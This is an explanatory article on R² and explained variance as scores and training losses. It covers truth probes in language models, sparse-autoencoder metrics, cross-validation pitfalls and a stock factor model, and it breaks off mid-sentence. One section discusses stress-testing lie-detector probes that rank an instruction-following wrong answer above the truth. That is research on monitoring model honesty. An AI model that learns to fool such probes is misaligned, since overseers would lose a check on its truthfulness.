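# Explained variance as a training objective: when R² rewards features that track a proxy

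## R², learned representations and proxies: the basic terms

R², the coefficient of determination, measures how much of the variation in a set of recorded values a prediction accounts for. Statisticians use it to judge how well a regression fits. Neural network researchers also train networks to maximise it and use it to rank the features they find inside networks. The recorded values are often a proxy for something that can't be recorded directly, so a feature can get a high R² by tracking the proxy.

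For example, when a language model processes the sentence "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", the numbers it computes may include a quantity that is high for true sentences and low for false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for such a quantity in the LLaMA-2 models. Using short true and false statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, they found directions in the models' internal numbers that separated true statements from false ones. The directions carried over between topics. In the larger models, a direction fitted only to number comparisons classified the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy.

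Marks and Tegmark concede that their data cannot show whether such a direction tracks truth or what people generally believe. Their statements are simple and uncontroversial, so the true ones are also the ones that most people accept. When two properties agree on every item in a dataset, any score computed on that dataset is the same for both. They did rule out another explanation, that the direction tracks how likely the text is. Among their negated Spanish sentences, truth and the probability that the model gave to the sentence correlated at −0.89, and directions fitted to likely versus unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of that kind. They had no similar sentences that separated truth from popular belief. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) sum up the wider criticism that such a method may find how commonly people hold a belief,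 or what a person mentioned in the text would think.

The worry is greater when the labels come from people. One of Marks and Tegmark's test sets consists of machine-written claims that people marked true or false. Marks and Tegmark kept only the claims on which the labellers agreed, including "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which was labelled true. This filter removes disagreement but keeps any mistakes or conventions the labellers shared.

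### Activations, features, probes and autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer for one input is an *activation*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Many studies take their activations from this stream. Marks and Tegmark used activations from the punctuation mark at the end of each statement, because swapping activations around that point changed how the model classified the whole statement.

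A *representation* is any vector computed from an input, such as an activation or the shorter or sparser vector that a second network derives from it. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more of the property the input has. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sets a stricter standard with two requirements. A feature must predict the presence of a concept, which is the only requirement R² helps to assess, and it must also change the model's behaviour when a researcher turns it up or down.

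A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a label from activations. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation h and a direction θ, then adds a constant β. Fitting the probe means choosing θ and β so that its outputs are close to the labels.

An *autoencoder* learns, without labels, to turn a vector into an intermediate code and then rebuild the vector from that code. Each unit of the code is called a *latent*. An ordinary autoencoder has a code narrower than the vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead has a very wide code, and training keeps all but a few latents at zero on any one input, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature, but nothing in the definition guarantees this.

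### Computing R²

Write yᵢ for the recorded values, ŷᵢ for the predictions and ȳ for the mean of the recorded values. Then

R² = 1 − SSE/SST, where SSE = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² and SST = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

SSE is the squared error of the predictions, and SST is the squared error from predicting the mean every time. Suppose ten people judge each of five statements, and the recorded value for each statement is the number of people who call it true.

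| Statement | Recorded value | Probe A | Squared error | Probe B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 36 |
| Sum | 25 | | 4 | | 80 |

The mean is 5, so SST is 9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9 = 20. Probe A has an R² of 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. A constant guess of 5 would get 0. Probe B has the order backwards and gets 1 − 80/20 = −3, which is far worse than guessing the mean. R² cannot exceed 1 but has no lower bound. Gundersen points out in *Coefficient of Determination* that an ordinary least-squares regression with an intercept cannot have a negative R² on the data it was fitted to, because predicting the mean is always one of the possible fits. Negative values do occur on new data, or with a neural network in place of the regression.

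The ratio SSE/SST is called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). "Explained" here means only "predicted", so two effects of a common cause can explain all of each other's variance even though neither influences the other.

R² is *cross-sectional* when the sum runs over many units at one time, such as the returns of 3,000 stocks in March or a probe's outputs on 1,000 statements. The alternative is to sum over time for one unit, such as a single stock over 3,000 trading days. A variable can explain one kind of variation but not the other. The central bank's interest rate may account for much of a stock's movement over the years, but in any given month it is the same for every stock, so on its own it explains none of the differences between them. Cross-sectional work usually refits the regression coefficients for each period, which matters when R² is used as a training loss.

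### Three uses of "explained variance"

Papers on neural networks apply the phrase to three different calculations.

In the first, the activation is the predictor and the label is the target, as with probe A. A high value means that the label is readable from the activation. What counts as high depends on the data, as Garg (2026) shows in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies into one estimate, then probed them for a quantity that correct pooling requires. When the mix of studies changed, the best R² obtainable from the full input dropped from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's R² dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. The probe recovered 78% of the range between what a few simple inputs already predict and that ceiling before the change, and 82% after it, so the drop in the probe's R² alone doesn't show that the representation was damaged.

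In the second, the latents are the predictor, and the target is the whole activation vector they reconstruct. The squared errors are summed over all the vector's coordinates, and the baseline is the mean activation. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives the formula in its FVU form: 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 1 for one no better than the mean, and more than 1 for one that is worse. Formulas vary, and *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), for example, keeps the name but does not subtract the mean. In a typical result, from *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE with 8,192 latents reconstructed 768-dimensional activations from an image model with an explained variance of 0.9978. The calculation uses no human labels, so the figure cannot show whether any latent corresponds to something a person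 would call a feature.

The third reverses the direction of a probe, using a known property to predict the activations. It measures how much activations vary because statements differ in truth, or in topic. Marks and Tegmark call a feature salient when the activations have large variance along its direction. Salient features can be uninteresting. When they read activations from the last word of a statement instead of the punctuation, the directions of greatest variance sometimes only grouped statements by that word, so true and false statements ending in "China" fell into the same cluster.

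The three values can differ greatly for the same network. If an activation has two independent coordinates, one for topic with a variance of 99 and one for truth with a variance of 1, a probe can predict truth from the second coordinate with an R² of 1, even though truth accounts for only 1% of the activation variance. An autoencoder that keeps topic and discards truth still explains 99% of the variance. Variance can be even more unevenly distributed in real models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of activation variance, most of which lay along a single direction, but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

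### Quantity of interest, label and proxy

The *quantity of interest*, Q, is what the researcher wants a feature to track. The *label*, Y, is the recorded value used in the R² formula. A *proxy* is a measurable variable that stands in for Q but may not always track it. The label can be a proxy, and so can an input property that correlates with the label.

What counts as a proxy depends on what the researcher wants to measure. For Marks and Tegmark, Q is factual truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, want to know what the model itself holds to be true, so for them even a factually perfect label is a proxy. Their example is "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but if Bissau never appeared in the model's training data, the model has no belief about it for a probe to find. They argue that a probe fitted to such labels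 picks up the labellers' choices. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports nearly the reverse problem. Probes trained on true and false statements and then applied to a model's own answers may follow the model's belief more closely than the facts, which is a failure only for a researcher who wants to measure the facts.

A probe trained on correct labels can still learn a proxy. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on questions where truth conflicts with obedience to instructions. In one example, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, but the right answer is given in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. A probe's score is how often it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, with 0.5 as chance. A probe trained on city and translation statements like Marks and Tegmark's, adapted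 to chat, scored 0.105 on Llama 3.3 70B, which means it ranked the obedient wrong answer higher about nine times in ten. The same probe scored 1.000 on a test where truth conflicted with how likely the text was, so it had avoided the likelihood proxy but not the obedience one. Another probe, whose training data included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, scored 1.000 on both tests. Truth probes like these are usually trained to maximise a classification likelihood instead of R², but the problem came from which properties occurred together in the training data, so training for R² would have had the same problem.

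That remedy requires examples on which Q and the proxy differ, and someone who can label them. Such examples are not hard to find when the proxy is popular belief. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote statements that were once widely accepted and are now known to be false, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They still allow that their truth probes may be tracking coherence or likelihood. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a harder possibility, that a model might always rely on a mechanism that departs from truth only on examples people cannot check. No labels would then be available to distinguish that mechanism from truth.

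### R² as a report and R² as an objective

If R² is used only to evaluate a finished model, small errors in the labels make the score slightly inaccurate but don't change the model. Training to maximise R² tries many candidate features and keeps those that raise the score, so errors in the labels also influence what the network learns.

In the five-statement example, suppose that statements 3 and 5 are true and the rest false, and that statement 4 is a popular misconception, which six people in ten accept. A feature that tracked truth perfectly would take one value on the false statements and another on the true ones. Its best predictions would be the average recorded values, 4 for each false statement and 6.5 for each true one. Its squared errors would add up to 12.5, for an R² of 0.375. Probe A predicts 7 for the misconception and only 4 for statement 3, which is true, but its R² is 0.80.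 Both figures accurately measure how well each predicts opinion, so a training run that maximises R² will keep probe A and discard the feature that tracks truth perfectly.

More data or a better optimiser would only make that choice more reliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) makes the point about circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a particular behaviour inside a network. Researchers rate a proposed circuit by how little the model's output changes when they replace the computation outside it. They use that rating both to search for circuits and to evaluate the ones they find, so a better search helps only if the rating favours the better circuit. In tests on models with known mechanisms and on ordinary language models, three different versions of the rating repeatedly ranked worse circuits above better ones.

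High R² and good tracking often go together, but one can occur without the other for five reasons. The formula for R² may change from one paper to the next. The training procedure may refit the readout, the final regression from features to label, on every sample. The labels may contain random error, or they may contain error that depends on something in the input, which a network can learn. When the target is an activation, variance gives the most weight to large or frequent signals, whether or not the model uses them much.

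## Why the same features can get different R² values

R² depends on the sample and the formula as well as the feature. Changing the sample or the formula can lower the score from near 1 to below 0, even though the network's computation stays the same.

### The spread of the sample

Suppose a label Y equals a feature X plus random noise with a variance of 1. In a sample where X also has a variance of 1, the label's total variance is 2. Predicting Y from X leaves the noise unexplained, so R² is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. In a sample where X has a variance of 9, the total is 10 and R² is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Both samples have the same relation between X and Y and the same typical error size of 1.

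A probe for how favourable a film review is will tend to have a higher R² on a mix of one-star and five-star reviews than on a mix of four-star and five-star reviews, even if it is equally accurate on every kind of review. If one paper reports an R² of 0.9 for a feature and another reports 0.5, the network in the second paper may represent the feature just as well as the network in the first.

Which of two features gets the higher R² can also depend on the sample. Suppose people rate how believable some statements are, and each rating is the sum of two independent quantities: how well the evidence supports the statement and how familiar it sounds. If support has a variance of 4 across the dataset and familiarity a variance of 1, a feature that tracks support gets an R² of 0.8 and a feature that tracks familiarity gets 0.2. In a dataset where the variances are reversed, the scores are reversed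 too, even though the raters judge statements in the same way. A researcher who wants the score to favour support should choose statements that differ a lot in support and little in familiarity.

Small test sets can produce much larger swings in R². *Figuring Out Figure 1* (Simmons, 2026) reanalysed replications of a psychology experiment in which people imagined having a ticket, either paid for or free, to a football game on a freezing day. They rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to go. An earlier paper had predicted these ratings from the experimental group alone and scored the predictions by 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts (folds) and predicts each part with a model fitted to the other nine.

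In one sample of 113 people, the models for the first and ninth folds made nearly the same predictions, but their R² values were 0.019 and −8.077. The first-fold model predicted 6.66 for the control group and 1.15 more for the treatment group, while the ninth-fold model predicted 6.39 and 1.19 more. Nobody in the ninth fold had answered below 7, and most had answered 9. The baseline in R² is the mean of the data being scored, which was 8.73 for this fold, but the people used to fit the model had a mean of only 6.91. Predicting 8.73 for everyone in the fold left very little error, and no model could have learned to do so from the other nine folds.

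The earlier paper took its negative scores as a sign of overfitting. Simmons checked this by comparing the models' errors on new people with their errors on the people they were fitted to. The two were almost equal in all 15 samples, and in 13 the root mean squared error was slightly smaller on the new people. When Simmons used three large folds instead of ten small ones, the average R² for the sample of 113 rose from −0.881 to 0.027, even though each model had less data to learn from. A truth probe scored separately on several small topics could have the same problem if nearly all the labels in one topic were the same.

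### The function fitted to the feature

Even on one sample, "X explains 80% of the variance in Y" can mean two things. *X explains Z% of the variance in Y*, an essay on the definition, starts with a meaning that involves no model. The unexplained fraction is the average variance of Y among cases that share a value of X, weighted by how common each value is, divided by the total variance of Y. No function of X can leave a smaller fraction unexplained.

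In practice most values of X occur only once, so researchers fit a function and compute R² from its predictions. In the essay's example, X is the side length of a cube of water and Y is a noisy measurement of its volume. A cubic curve explains nearly all the variance. The best straight line explains less, and a badly chosen line predicts worse than the mean. If the sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre and the measurements are exact, the best line gets an R² of 0.84. The side completely determines the volume, so the missing 0.16 comes entirely from using a straight line. A low R² from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that an activation lacks the information.

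### Shifted and rescaled predictions

Researchers also use at least three formulas under the name R² or "explained variance". One is 1 − SSE/SST, as defined earlier. Another replaces the squared error with the variance of the errors, which subtracts the average error first, so a constant offset doesn't lower the score. The third is the squared correlation between predictions and labels, which is unaffected by offset or scale. All three are equal for a least-squares regression with an intercept, scored on the data it was fitted to, but they can differ for other predictions.

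In the five-statement example, probe A's predictions were close to the recorded values, while probe B ranked the statements in exactly the reverse order.

| Predictions | 1 − SSE/SST | 1 − variance of errors / variance of labels | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probe A, plus 2 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probe A, doubled | −6.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Probe B | −3.00 | −3.00 | 1.00 |

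Adding 2 to every prediction makes probe A score worse than a constant guess under the first formula but doesn't change the other two scores. Probe B gets a perfect squared correlation because reversing its predictions would reproduce the labels exactly.

The right formula depends on how the researcher will use the feature. A latent's scale is usually arbitrary, and in many methods so is its sign, so the squared correlation is a reasonable measure of whether the latent varies with the label. It equals the R² the latent would get after a regression refitted its slope and intercept on the same sample. It's a poor measure if the researcher plans to use the predictions without refitting, for instance to flag every statement with a predicted value below 5. Yoo, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *A dimensional R2 regression metric*, compare correlation and the error-variance version with other scores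 but don't count either as a proper regression metric.

The choice of formula can also depend on a software default. As Simmons points out, caret, a popular R package for cross-validation, squares the correlation within each fold and so never returns a negative R². The Python package scikit-learn uses the first formula, so the same predictions can get a positive score from caret and a negative one from scikit-learn. *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs*, a user's report on several sparse autoencoder training runs, uses the error-variance version, with the variances of the errors and of the activations each summed over coordinates before dividing, so an SAE that missed every activation by the same vector would score 1.

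### Two formulas for whole activations

When the target is a vector, the researcher must also decide how to combine the errors on different inputs. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, found two versions of the fraction of variance unexplained in use for SAEs. Write xₙ for an activation, x̂ₙ for its reconstruction, μ for the mean activation and N for the number of activations. Then

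ratio of averages = Σ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / Σ‖xₙ − μ‖²

average of ratios = (1/N) Σ ( ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / ‖xₙ − μ‖² )

The first is the usual FVU. The second divides each activation's error by that activation's own squared distance from the mean, then averages the results. An error of the same size therefore counts for more when the activation is close to the mean, and an activation exactly at the mean would require dividing by zero.

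Suppose two activations from a larger dataset have squared distances of 100 and 1 from the dataset's mean. One SAE reconstructs both with a squared error of 1. Another reconstructs the closer activation perfectly and the farther one with a squared error of 50.

| | Error on the far activation | Error on the near activation | Explained variance, ratio of averages | Explained variance, average of ratios |
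|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.495 |
| Second SAE | 50 | 0 | 0.505 | 0.750 |

The first SAE is much better by the usual formula and clearly worse by the other.

Heimersheim found the discrepancy after publishing a comparison that depended on it. Heimersheim was testing whether the high explained variance of SAEs is good evidence that activations are built from sparse features. The experiment sorted activations from the small language model Pythia-70M into thousands of clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster, which amounts to an SAE with one active latent. In the first version of the results, clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched it. But the clustering scores used the ratio of averages, while the SAE scores came from the SAEBench test suite, whose code used the average of ratios.

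Scored with the same formula as SAEs, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones. Heimersheim now regards the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs. The original code also had a less important mistake. It did not subtract the mean activation when computing the total variance, which made the total too large and the unexplained fraction too small. Correcting this lowered one clustering score from 0.80 to 0.72 and another from 0.89 to 0.86.

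The disagreement is usually milder than in the two-activation example. Among the SAEs that Heimersheim plotted, the two versions were roughly proportional within a layer, so both would rank the SAEs similarly. But the ratio differed across layers, so no single factor could convert published scores from one version to the other.

Heimersheim found the average of ratios in the code of both SAEBench and SAELens, a software library for SAEs, and contacted the SAEBench authors about replacing it or offering both versions. Scores with the same name may therefore not be comparable across releases of these tools. The *SAEBench* paper (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes reconstruction quality by mean squared error and by how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. A later benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), gives the usual formula for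 explained variance, which divides average squared error by total variance.

### Pooling and averaging across channels

A similar choice arises for data with several channels, such as the coordinates of a vector. A researcher can compute an R² for each channel and average them, or sum the squared errors and the variances across channels and compute a single R² from the totals.

Suppose one channel has a variance of 100 and a mean squared error of 10, and another is nearly constant, with a variance of 0.01 and a mean squared error of 0.05. The per-channel R² values are 0.90 and −4, so their average is −1.55. The pooled value is 1 − 10.05/100.01, or 0.90. Pooling weights each channel's R² by its variance, so the nearly constant channel has almost no effect.

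Yoo and colleagues recommend pooling for this reason. They trained recurrent networks to reproduce the activity of neurons in mice reaching for an object, and compared the two scores over 22 recording sessions. In two sessions, quiet channels made the averaged R² strongly negative at one setting of the smoothing filter, while the pooled score had no such outliers. They assume that signals usually vary more than noise, which they consider typical of images, audio and neural recordings.

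If the low-variance channel carries the quantity of interest, pooled R² can be high even when the features miss that quantity, as with the autoencoder that kept topic and discarded truth. Averaging R² over coordinates doesn't fully solve this, because the average depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the activation space leaves every distance and the pooled R² unchanged, but it mixes the coordinates and changes their separate R² values.

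R² also depends on how cross-validation folds are combined. Simmons argues that the psychology paper should have pooled its predictions from all ten folds before computing R². Pooling raises the lowest score among the 15 samples from −0.881 to −0.151 and the median from −0.128 to −0.031.

### Correlated predictors

When features are uncorrelated, their separate R² values add up to the R² of a regression that uses all of them, so it is clear how much variance each one explains. For correlated features, neuroscientists commonly draw overlapping circles, where the overlap represents variance that either feature could explain. *Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn* (Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen, 2025) shows that this picture can fail badly.

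One of their cases applies well to proxies. Let truth and popularity be independent, each with a variance of 1, and let the label be truth. One latent equals truth plus popularity and has an R² of 0.5. Another equals popularity alone and has an R² of 0. Together they have an R² of 1, because subtracting the second from the first leaves exactly truth. In a Venn diagram of explained variance, the overlap between the two latents' circles would have to be −0.5.

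The scores alone don't provide a fair way to split the total R² of 1 between these latents. If the popularity latent enters the regression first, it adds nothing and the mixed latent adds 1. If the mixed latent enters first, each adds 0.5. A researcher who ranked latents by their individual R² would discard the popularity latent, which is needed to remove the proxy from the mixed latent.

Redundant features cause the opposite problem. Two copies of a latent with an R² of 0.8 have separate scores that sum to 1.6, but together they explain only 0.8 of the variance. Separate scores can also sum to the joint R² by coincidence, so a matching sum doesn't show that the features are independent. If two latents correlate with the label at 0.6 and 0.3 and with each other at 0.8, their separate R² values are 0.36 and 0.09, and their joint R² is 0.45. Xiang and colleagues calculate that the joint R²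 exceeds the sum of the separate ones for half of all possible sets of correlations among a label and two predictors. On held-out data, adding a predictor can lower R² through overfitting, which would make its supposed share of the variance negative.

A statement such as "this latent explains 5% of the variance" is therefore incomplete without a list of the latents already in the model.

### Comparisons on a fixed sample

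R² is still useful for comparing models on the same data. With the first formula, R² equals 1 − MSE/V, where MSE is the mean squared error and V is the variance of the labels. If the inputs and labels are the same for every model, V is constant, so the model with the highest R² always has the lowest mean squared error.

R² also has no units, and its reference points are easy to interpret, which is why Yoo and colleagues prefer it to raw error. Error alone can mislead too. In the example with noise of variance 1, suppose X has a variance of only 0.1. Predicting from X gives a root mean squared error of 1.00, as in the wider samples, but guessing the mean now gives 1.05. The R² of 0.09 shows that X does little to distinguish these cases. Someone comparing probes across datasets needs both R² and the error, along with the variance of the labels.

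Switching from R² to squared error doesn't fix the proxy problem, though. In the popular misconception example, probe A also has a lower mean squared error (0.8) than the feature that tracked truth perfectly (2.5).

Training on R² is equivalent to training on squared error, provided V, the variance of the labels, stays constant. If a program computes R² separately on each batch of data and averages the results, V changes from batch to batch. Each batch's squared error is then divided by a different V, so an error of a given size lowers the average R² most in the batches where the labels vary least.

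## Cross-sectional R² as a loss function

In *Deep Risk Model*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network with a loss that averages R² over batches in this way. Each batch contains one day's returns on all the stocks listed in China, and the program refits the regression for every batch.

They wanted to estimate the risk of stock portfolios, which depends on how the stocks move together. The covariance matrix of the stocks' returns describes this, but for 3,000 stocks it has about 4.5 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few years of daily prices. Analysts therefore assume that a few shared factors produce most of the common movement. Each stock has an *exposure* to every factor. For example, small companies' shares often rise and fall together, so a company's size can serve as its exposure to a "size" factor. With ten factors, an analyst needs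 to estimate only 55 variances and covariances for the factors, plus one leftover variance for each stock.

Human experts took decades to design the standard factors. Lin and colleagues gave their network ten of them as inputs, including size, recent price trend and the ratio of book value to price, and trained it to compute better exposures from the factors' past values. One branch of the network processes each stock's history separately, and another also compares the stock with related ones. They trained the network on data from 2009 to 2014, tuned it on 2015 and 2016, and tested it on January 2017 to February 2020.

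### How the loss works

For N stocks and K factors, the network's output is a matrix F with N rows and K columns, where each row contains one stock's exposures. The program regresses the day's returns y on F by least squares. This gives one coefficient per factor, b = (FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀy, which finance researchers call the factor's return for the day. The fitted returns are

Fb = Py, where P = F(FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀ.

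The matrix P projects y onto the span of F, the set of all weighted sums of its columns. The loss is the unexplained share, ‖y − Py‖²/‖y‖², averaged over days. Because the error y − Py is perpendicular to the fitted returns Py, their squared lengths add up to ‖y‖². This gives a simpler form:

R² = ‖Py‖²/‖y‖².

This version doesn't subtract the mean return, so it matches the earlier definition of R² only on days when the average return is zero.

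Suppose four stocks return 3, 1, −1 and −3 percent, and their exposures to a single factor are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The least-squares coefficient is 2, so the fitted returns are 2, 2, −2 and −2. Their squares sum to 16 and the squares of the actual returns sum to 20, so R² is 0.8.

Training changes the network's weights to increase this number. It doesn't store the coefficient of 2, because the next day's regression will produce a new one.

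### Mixing the factors leaves R² unchanged

Let A be any invertible K × K matrix, and replace F with FA, so that each new factor is a mixture of the old ones. The new projection is

FA(AᵀFᵀFA)⁻¹AᵀFᵀ = FAA⁻¹(FᵀF)⁻¹(Aᵀ)⁻¹AᵀFᵀ = P.

A network that outputs size and momentum gets the same loss as one that outputs their sum and their difference, because both produce the same fitted returns and therefore the same R². Flipping a factor's sign or multiplying it by 1,000 doesn't change the loss either.

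Maximising R² therefore can't determine what any single factor represents. In the earlier example with truth and popularity, a network that outputs the two separately gets the same R² as one that outputs popularity and the sum of both. A researcher who examined the second network one output at a time would find none that represents truth alone. Comparing two trained networks' projections P is a better way to tell whether they have learned the same thing than matching up their columns.

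### The largest shared movements get the highest score

Although R² doesn't determine the individual factors, it does determine which span is best. Suppose first that the exposures stay fixed over T days and can take any values. Each day's R² equals yᵀPy/‖y‖², so the average over days is

tr(PS), where S = (1/T) Σ yyᵀ/‖y‖²

and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The best P projects onto the K eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues, and the maximum average R² is the sum of those eigenvalues. All the eigenvalues together sum to 1. If the largest are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.03, the best single factor explains 25% of the variance on an average day, and the best pair explains 30%.

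This is principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, applied after rescaling every day's returns to the same total size. A market crash therefore counts no more than a quiet day. Lin and colleagues' network can also change the exposures when its inputs change. Its ideal output for any given inputs would be the top eigenvectors of S, with S averaged over the returns that might follow.

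The factors that maximize R² depend only on how much of the movement in returns is shared. If the quantity of interest moves returns less than K other things do, the best K factors by this measure may leave it out.

### A factor can score highly when its effect keeps reversing

Suppose the four stocks in the example return −3, −1, 1 and 3 percent the next day. The regression gives a coefficient of −2, and R² is 0.8 again. Keeping the first day's coefficient would have given an R² of −2.4. Over the two days every stock's return averaged zero, so the factor was no help in predicting which stocks would do better, yet its average R² was 0.8.

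In a larger example, two uncorrelated factors each have exposures with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first returns either +2% or −2% each day, with equal probability, and the second returns 0.1% every day. Movements specific to single stocks add a variance of 4, in squared percentage points. The first factor then explains 4/8.01 of the variance, or about 50%, and the second explains about 0.1%. A network trained to maximize R², with room for one factor, would learn the first, even though an investor looking for high average returns would want the second, which adds up to about 25% over 250 trading days.

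The first factor is the right choice for estimating risk. A portfolio with a large exposure to it can lose 2% in a day, and the manager needs to know this even if nobody can predict the direction. Lin and colleagues observed such reversals. The coefficient of one of their ten learned factors changed from mostly positive to mostly negative during the test period, which they suggest may reflect a change in how investors were trading. It was statistically significant on 45.9% of days, counting effects in either direction.

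Some asset-pricing researchers report two scores to separate these uses. *Autoencoder asset pricing models and economic restrictions* (Nechvátalová, 2025) tests a network that computes each stock's exposures from the previous month's data. *Total R²* multiplies these exposures by factor returns calculated from the current month's stock returns. *Predictive R²* uses the average of past factor returns instead, so a factor improves this score only if its returns tend to keep the same sign. On US stocks from 1987 to 2018, total R² was 13.27% and predictive R² was 0.21%.

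Total R² and predictive R² can also move in opposite directions. In a US dataset with more information about each company, restricting the sample to large, frequently traded stocks raised total R² from 13.37% to 24.95% but lowered predictive R² from 0.54% to 0.38%. The international results had the same pattern. A researcher who had only total R² would conclude that the model worked much better on the large stocks.

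A model with a low predictive R² can still be useful, because monthly returns are mostly noise. Nechvátalová points out that an investor needs only the right ranking of stocks, which squared error measures poorly. Some portfolios built from the model's predictions did beat the market after trading costs.

### Penalties for collinearity and instability

Training on R² alone often gave Lin and colleagues highly correlated factors. Two nearly identical factors span the same plane as two perpendicular ones, provided they differ at all, so both pairs give the same loss. But the regression coefficients on nearly identical factors are unstable. They might be 50 and −49 one day and −30 and 31 the next, even though the factors' combined effect hardly varies. The covariance estimate uses the history of these coefficients, so the swings damage it.

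The usual measure of collinearity is the variance inflation factor (VIF), 1/(1 − Rᵢ²), where Rᵢ² is the R² from predicting factor i from all the others. It equals 1 for an uncorrelated factor and about 5.3 for two factors with a correlation of 0.9. Calculating it directly would require one extra regression per factor at each step. Lin and colleagues show that when the factors have equal variance, the VIFs sum to N times tr((FᵀF)⁻¹), so they add this trace to the loss with a weight λ. At λ = 0.001, the VIF could still exceed 5. At their chosen value of 0.01, all ten factors had VIFs between about 1.0 and 1.3.

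The penalty still doesn't identify individual factors. If ten factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, rotating them produces another set with the same properties, penalty and R². Ten factors can rotate through 45 independent angles. Other parts of the training, such as splitting the network into two branches, may favour some rotations, but there is no reason to expect those to match anything an analyst would recognise. Lin and colleagues say their factors lack interpretability and leave explaining them to future work.

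Lin and colleagues also needed the exposures to change slowly, because the covariance estimate treats them as constant over the period it covers. A network trained to explain only the next day's returns produced unstable exposures, so they trained it to explain each of the next 20 days' returns from the same exposures and smoothed its output over time. The correlation between one day's exposures and the next day's then ranged from 0.966 to 0.998.

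The published formula for the 20-day loss fits the coefficients to day t and applies them to later days. If the direction of a factor's later returns is unpredictable, the expected loss for a later day under this formula is 1 plus ‖Py‖²/‖y′‖², where y is the return on day t and y′ the return on the later day. The network could then minimise the loss by explaining as little of day t as possible. Since the trained factors explain about 30% of daily variance, the program probably refitted the coefficients for each later day. With refitting, the 20-day term would favour exposures that remain relevant, but it would not penalise a factor whose effect kept changing sign.

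### Higher R² sometimes went with higher risk

Lin and colleagues compared their learned factors with the ten expert factors and with the top principal components of the previous 252 days' returns. They also tested versions with 20 components or 20 learned factors.

To test the covariance estimates, they used each one to build a *minimum-variance portfolio*, the combination of stocks with the lowest estimated risk. They then measured how much each portfolio's value actually varied, expressed as annual volatility, which should be lower for a better estimate. One version of the portfolio allowed short selling, which is betting that a stock will fall, and another did not.

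| Factors | R² | Volatility | Volatility without short selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 expert factors | 29.8% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| 10 principal components | 30.1% | 18.6% | 13.5% |
| 10 learned factors | 30.4% | 12.3% | 12.9% |
| 20 principal components | 30.7% | 16.5% | 16.2% |
| 20 learned factors | 31.7% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

Replacing the expert factors with ten principal components raised R² slightly but increased volatility from 12.6% to 18.6%, worse than the market's 18.4%. Replacing them with ten learned factors raised R² by a similar amount and reduced volatility. Going from 10 to 20 principal components raised R², lowered one portfolio's volatility and increased the other's.

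In seven of the ten pairs of rows, the model with the higher R² had the lower volatility when short selling was allowed. In the other three, the model with the higher R² used principal components. R² was a good guide for choosing between 10 and 20 learned factors but a poor one for choosing between methods.

R² and portfolio risk measure different parts of the estimate. R² uses coefficients fitted to the same returns it scores, while the portfolio depends on a forecast of how those coefficients will vary. The largest shared movements also dominate R², but a minimum-variance portfolio concentrates on the combinations of stocks with the lowest estimated risk, so it can do badly if the model underestimates the risk of a few of them. Lin and colleagues themselves attribute the weakness of principal components to overfitting past returns.

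The R² values are close together partly because the models share many factors. All the covariance estimates also used a country factor and 29 industry factors. If the reported R² comes from the same regressions, a large share of each 30% comes from these common factors, and differences of half a point may matter more than they seem to.

### The R² of random factors

Adding a column to a regression can't lower R² on the data used to fit it, even if the column contains random numbers. With an intercept in the regression, the returns of N stocks can vary around their mean in N − 1 independent directions. K columns of random numbers span K of these directions, chosen without regard to the returns, so on average they explain a share of

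K/(N − 1).

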